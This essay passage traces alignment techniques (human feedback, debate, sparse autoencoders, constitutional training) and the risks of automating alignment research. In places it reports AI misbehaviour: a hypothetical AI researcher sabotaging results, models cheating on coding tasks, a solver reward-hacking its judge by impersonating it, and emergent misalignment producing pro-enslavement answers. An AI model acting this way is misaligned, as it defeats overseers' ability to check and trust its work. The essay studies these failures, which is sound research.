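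Carlsmith's main concern is how people would check the work. For some tasks, people can use a single score to judge whether a result is better. Much alignment research is more like ordinary science, where people can test predictions based on an interpretation. The rest is conceptual, such as judging an overall safety strategy, and people can check it only by thinking and arguing. They often fail to agree even about conceptual research done by humans. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work.

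The plan fails if an AI doing the research secretly pursues its own aims and sabotages its results. It could also fail if there aren't enough good examples to train on, or if a company gives it too little compute. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, doesn't think automation removes the need for restraint. In *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, he writes that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI won't destroy humanity.

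### When small tests give the wrong answer

The effectiveness of alignment techniques can change with scale too. Suppose that with technique P, a small model misbehaves in 2% of tests, and this rate doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. With technique Q, the small model misbehaves in 8% of tests, but the rate halves with every tenfold increase. The two rates are equal at ten times the compute. At 1,000 times the compute, P's rate is 16% and Q's is 1%. A team that chose between them at the start of the five years' notice, using only the small model, would pick P, even though Q works better on the largest model.

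Small models can also make a good research programme look hopeless. A commenter on Soares's note says that people can't interpret the detectors learned by small image networks trained on handwritten digits, but can mostly interpret those of larger networks trained on ImageNet. A team with only the small networks might have given up on interpreting networks. But ImageNet's photographs are also far more varied than the digits, and that variety may matter as much as the networks' size.

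As with other methods, the remedy is to test at several sizes and look at the trend, which requires access to large models. A laboratory with 1% of the leading company's compute needs a hundredfold increase to train a model of the same size. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it is 3.3 years behind, which is a serious delay compared with five years' notice.

For many questions, the laboratory can test a finished model, if the company allows it, for much less than it would cost to train one itself. But access to a finished model isn't enough for experiments that require new training runs. Carlsmith gives the example of a future in which ordinary training produces models that scheme against their developers. Researchers would then have to try many different ways of training from the start, and the compute needed could grow quickly.

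### If AI speeds up one kind of research more than the other

Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving AI probably won't set off an explosion in capabilities. But a much smaller speedup could cause trouble if it helps capability research more than alignment research.

Suppose each new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and 12 months to align. Development consists entirely of experiments, while alignment takes nine months of experiments and three months of interpreting the results. If AI makes experiments ten times faster but doesn't speed up interpreting them, development takes 1.2 months and alignment takes 3.9. More than three generations are then developed in the time it takes to align one.

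The result changes if some experiments can't go faster because they have to wait for large training runs. In the table, that wait takes up six of the original 12 months, and AI speeds up only the other experiments.

| Which work has to wait for large runs? | Months to develop a generation | Months to align it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Development only | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Both | 6.6 | 9.3 |

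So if compute limits experiments as strongly as some estimates of substitution suggest, alignment could gain from automation, provided its own experiments work on small models. If alignment also needs large models, it falls behind again.

Carlsmith sees some reason for optimism, because capability researchers also have to check their AI systems' work. Models already cheat on the kind of coding tasks that capability research depends on, and companies have a strong commercial reason to fix this. The fixes might carry over to alignment research, but they could also come too late, since companies can automate research that has clear scores before anyone has learned to check research that lacks them.

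Companies also decide how to divide their compute. In the last row of the table, giving the alignment team enough compute to finish its large runs in half the time would cut its total from 9.3 months to 6.3, slightly less than development takes.

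## Have alignment techniques themselves waited for capable models?

Alignment research now has its own case histories, because researchers published several of today's techniques, or large parts of them, years before any language model could use them. The four tests for a shelved algorithm therefore apply here too. But a lack of capable models can delay an alignment technique, just as a lack of hardware can, because the technique needs a model to align.

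### Learning from human feedback

Most people can recognise a good summary, but nobody can write a formula for one. In learning from human feedback, a program called a reward model learns to predict people's judgements from thousands of examples they have judged. The AI system then trains to score well with the reward model, which judges millions of examples.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, an early method for training a program from human feedback. A person watched the program play Tetris and pressed one key to approve of a move or another to disapprove. A linear model, which multiplies each feature of the board by a weight and adds up the results, learned to predict the key presses. The program then made whichever move the model rated highest. Across nine trainers, it averaged 66 lines a game by the third game, when other learning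 programs cleared five at most. The best of those programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games.

TAMER didn't need a fast computer, and Knox and Stone suggested a neural network trained by backpropagation as an alternative to the linear model. TAMER's main limit was that it treated each key press as a judgment of what the program had just done, which works only if the trainer can tell right away whether a move was good.

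Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a neural network as the reward model and asked people to compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. If the reward model gives clip A a total of r_A and clip B a total of r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If the predicted rewards for two clips of behavior total 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. Elo ratings in chess convert differences in score into probabilities the same way. Reinforcement learning then trained the system to collect as much predicted reward as possible over time, so it could accept less reward now for more later. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

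Christiano and colleagues took their basic approach from papers published in 2012 and 2014, and much of their method for collecting comparisons from another 2012 paper. They describe their own contribution as making the approach work with deep reinforcement learning. Early experiments also led them to add details, such as assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which means the reward model never assigns a preference a probability above 95%.

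Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, moved the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They kept the reward model and the reinforcement learning but added a penalty for drifting away from the original language model:

reward = r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 22,000 times as likely. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is about 1, which is close to the typical spread of the reward model's scores. Without the penalty, the model produced strings of repeated words. Ziegler and colleagues also borrowed the penalty from earlier work.

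Ziegler and colleagues found a problem that nobody could have found without training a model. After 60,000 human comparisons, their summarization model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news stories and 96% of the time for Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the hired labellers only about 40% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a larger and more carefully collected set of comparisons, and models trained on it wrote better summaries than the human-written references.

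*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of many other prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Reinforcement learning came last, with the same kind of penalty for drifting.

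The team still had to solve several problems by experiment. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but the reward model memorised them when trained on them separately, so the team trained it on all the comparisons for a prompt together. Training a reward model with 175 billion weights could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion. Reinforcement learning also made the language model worse at translation and reading comprehension. Increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model never fully fixed this, but mixing in some of the original training text recovered most of the lost performance.

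Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest version took less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute.

The core of the 2017 method therefore carried over, and the additions came from earlier papers or from trials on language models. A questionable assumption also carried over. *SP3O* (2026) points out that most work still assumes people judge a clip only by the rewards within it, although Knox and others challenged this in 2022. Two clips may show a car covering the same distance, but people will like one less if it ends at the edge of a cliff. This problem probably matters less for chatbots, because labellers usually see the whole answer.

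A lack of hardware explains little of the delay after 2019. The small InstructGPT that beat GPT-3 had fewer weights than the largest GPT-2, though it had seen much more text and learned from a larger reward model. The developers seem to have mostly needed better data and more attempts.

### Debate

Human feedback fails when people can't tell whether an answer is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue over the answer in front of a human judge, and training them by rewarding whichever one the judge picks. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

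Suppose Alice says how many primes there are up to about a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong too, so Bob picks that half and Alice has to split it again. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

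Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that need only a moderate amount of memory but may take a very long time to solve. A judge who can only check one system's answer is limited to NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that conversational models in 2018 were far too weak for this. They tested a toy version, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. The classifier was 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen this way, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels.

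Other researchers used people in place of the missing models. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that human debaters could build long arguments containing a mistake that their opponents couldn't locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes new rules to deal with such arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked judges questions about a long text and gave them one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help the judges, and neither did the counter-arguments the researchers added in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022).

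*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clear success with capable models. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. After three rounds, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They scored 78% when a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Making the models more persuasive raised judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it when a single model advised them.

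These debaters had a text that the judge lacked, which is only one way for an AI system to know more than its overseer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found mixed results on tasks without this information gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) give a likely reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

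Those experiments used debate to judge finished models, but debate was originally proposed as a way to train them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared models trained to debate with models trained to argue alone. When each side gave one speech, judges saw the same format in both cases but were more accurate with the models trained to debate, so that training must have made the speeches themselves more useful.

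In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, in which a critic was trained to attack each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

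This is close to a test of the old method on new models, and it worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Kenton and colleagues think critics will fool the judge unless something restrains them. The 2018 proposal had called for short statements, so the limit partly restored a rule that might have seemed unimportant.

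The judges in that experiment were AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people and several models on little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When the researchers combined several people's judgments in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

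| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, six pixels | Image classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | Language models | 48% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | People | 60% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
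| Carro and colleagues, science and technology | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't statistically significant, but these results don't clearly show a reliable benefit for AI judges. People did benefit, though 57.6% is not much better than chance. Other formats may suit weak judges better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which the two models work through their disagreement step by step. The method beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judges but did slightly worse with stronger ones.

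Debate is the clearest example here of a technique that had to wait for capable models. The 2018 paper contained the game, the training method and a proof, but six years passed before model debaters clearly helped a judge. It also took experiments from 2024 to 2026 to show when debate works. Most of those experiments used questions with known answers, so nobody has yet shown that debate works on questions without them, where people need it most.

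### Sparse dictionary learning

Some alignment researchers want to read what a model is representing instead of judging what it writes. They can't do this by looking at one unit at a time, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many units.

Suppose two units hold three features, with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the units read −1 and 1.74, the simplest explanation is that the second feature is active at strength 2 and the others are off. The first unit alone would tell you little, since all three features affect it. Sparse dictionary learning looks for a set of patterns, the dictionary, that can explain every reading with only a few active features. It minimises

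(reading − sum of active patterns)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

where λ sets how strongly the method prefers few features.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field published this idea in *Nature* in 1996. When they applied it to small patches of natural photographs, the resulting patterns looked like short edges at various angles. They wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to similar edges, not to interpret artificial neural networks.

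Two groups applied the method inside language models in autumn 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 units and extracted more than 4,000 features. People could interpret many of them, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported similar results on other small models. Both groups used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that estimates the strengths of all the features in one pass. Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best strengths for every patch, which would be slow for billions of readings.

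By May 2024, Anthropic had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some of these features were about deception or flattery. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge constantly.

The method's reputation then fell. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a much simpler method that learns one direction from labelled examples, did better on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though Google DeepMind released a large new set of them for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for, so sparse autoencoders may be more useful for finding things nobody expected. It is still unclear how many of a model's features sparse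 autoencoders miss.

The mathematics existed 27 years earlier, but hardware doesn't fully explain the delay. Bricken's one-layer transformer was small enough for a laboratory to have trained it soon after the transformer appeared in 2017. But few people had a reason to look inside language models until the models became impressive, and someone also had to suggest that networks pack features together in this way.

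### Training on written principles

Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots written laws in 1942, but he didn't have to explain how a machine would apply them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a working method for training a language model with written principles. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a principle and rewrites it, then trains on the rewritten answers. It then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better. These choices replace human judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model used for reinforcement learning.

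The second half is the 2017 method with an AI labeller, so most of the technique already existed. It still needed a model that could understand a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer". Bai and colleagues tested models of various sizes on 438 comparisons of answers. Larger models judged them better, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion weights would match a reward model trained on human feedback. The models also judged considerably better when they wrote out their reasoning.

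In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and others at Anthropic replaced the list with a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity, and the largest models could work out much of the intended behaviour from it. Anthropic went further in January 2026 with a new constitution for Claude, which mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. An explanation is useful in training only if the model can apply it to cases that the text doesn't mention. A researcher in 2017 could have written the same document, but could not have tested whether explanations work better than rules.

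The approach can also fail if the model in training becomes more capable than its AI judge, because the model can then learn to fool the judge, as the solver did in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

### Emergent misalignment

So far the question has been whether people found solutions early. They also have to know which problems to solve.

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one of these examples. The code is meant to accept web addresses only within mycompany.com, but because a pair of backslashes is missing, it also accepts a-mycompany.com, which an attacker could register.

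The trained model wrote insecure code, but when Betley and colleagues asked it unrelated questions, it also said that AI should enslave people, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice. It did this in about 20% of its answers to a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. So the cause seems to have been what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than the code itself.

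Earlier writing on alignment had mostly warned that if developers reward the wrong thing, a capable system will pursue it very effectively. Ziegler and colleagues saw a case of this in 2019, when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward and the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that labellers had rated worst. That was alarming but easy to explain because the training rewarded it, whereas nobody had rewarded Betley's model for praising Nazis.

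Betley and colleagues checked whether experts could have predicted their result. Before publishing, they showed AI safety researchers a list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising.

In hindsight, earlier work had hinted at this. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and to answer questions about code, although its training contained very little of either. Bad behaviour might spread beyond the training examples in the same way. A 2023 forum post on the "Waluigi effect" also argued that a model trained to play a helpful character can easily switch to the opposite one. But neither led anyone to predict that insecure code would have this effect.

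It is less clear whether the discovery needed a highly capable model. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used harmful advice on medicine, money and sport to produce the effect in a Qwen2.5 model with only half a billion weights. Models in that family were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, training this one could have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or a sixth of GPT-3's total. A laboratory with that much compute might have found the effect several years earlier, if anyone had thought to look. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour.

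Once the effect was known, other groups could study it quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o and unexpectedly found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the misbehaviour. Monte MacDiarmid and others then showed that reward hacking during training can also lead to emergent misalignment, so developers may cause it without deliberately bad data.

Researchers now share a rough test for emergent misalignment. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, trains a model on risky financial advice, asks it 56 open-ended questions, and uses GPT-4o to score how well aligned each answer is. But emergent misalignment may be more than one effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compares several training sets and finds that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice resemble one another but differ from those trained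 on insecure code.

Researchers are also beginning to study prediction. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI model reads samples of training data, rates them on four properties that earlier experiments linked to emergent misalignment, and flags examples to remove. Such a screen could still miss harmful data whose individual examples look harmless.

### Which early work paid off

| Technique | Written down in workable form beforehand? | Would it have run on older hardware? | Does the old version work on current models? | What trials on capable models added |
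|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Yes, by 2017 | Yes, for games and simple robots | Partly; language needs the drifting penalty | Better labelling and ways to preserve other skills |
| Debate | Yes, in 2018 | Only with pixels or human debaters | Yes, if speeches are short | When it helps, and how critics cheat |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Yes, in 1996, for images | Yes, on small networks | Yes, with a faster way to estimate features | Which features exist, and where probes do better |
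| Written principles | No; only the reinforcement learning | No | No old version exists | Nearly everything |

Early work proved useful when it described a procedure that didn't depend on how the AI system worked inside. People can compare two answers, or judge a debate, whether the answers come from a linear model or a transformer. A general mathematical tool also remained useful, even though its inventors were studying vision. Researchers had to wait to study the parts that depended on how particular models and people behave, such as how labellers take shortcuts or how a critic fools a judge. Judging by emergent misalignment, early researchers were also poor at predicting which failures would appear.

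Only the work by Christiano, Irving and their colleagues is good evidence for preparing alignment techniques in advance. Knox and Stone wanted ordinary people to be able to train machines, and Olshausen and Field wanted to understand the brain. Their success is better evidence for broad research than for guessing what future AI systems will need.

These techniques are also a selected sample, because people remember the ones that worked. Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and few people outside the field could name one. Taylor and others' 2016 research agenda included ways to measure and limit an AI system's side effects and to stop it pursuing its goal too hard. Neither has become a standard part of training language models. Perhaps they were bad ideas, or perhaps the systems that need them don't exist yet. In 2022,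 after the two failed experiments with human judges, a historian would probably have counted debate among the ideas that hadn't been adopted.
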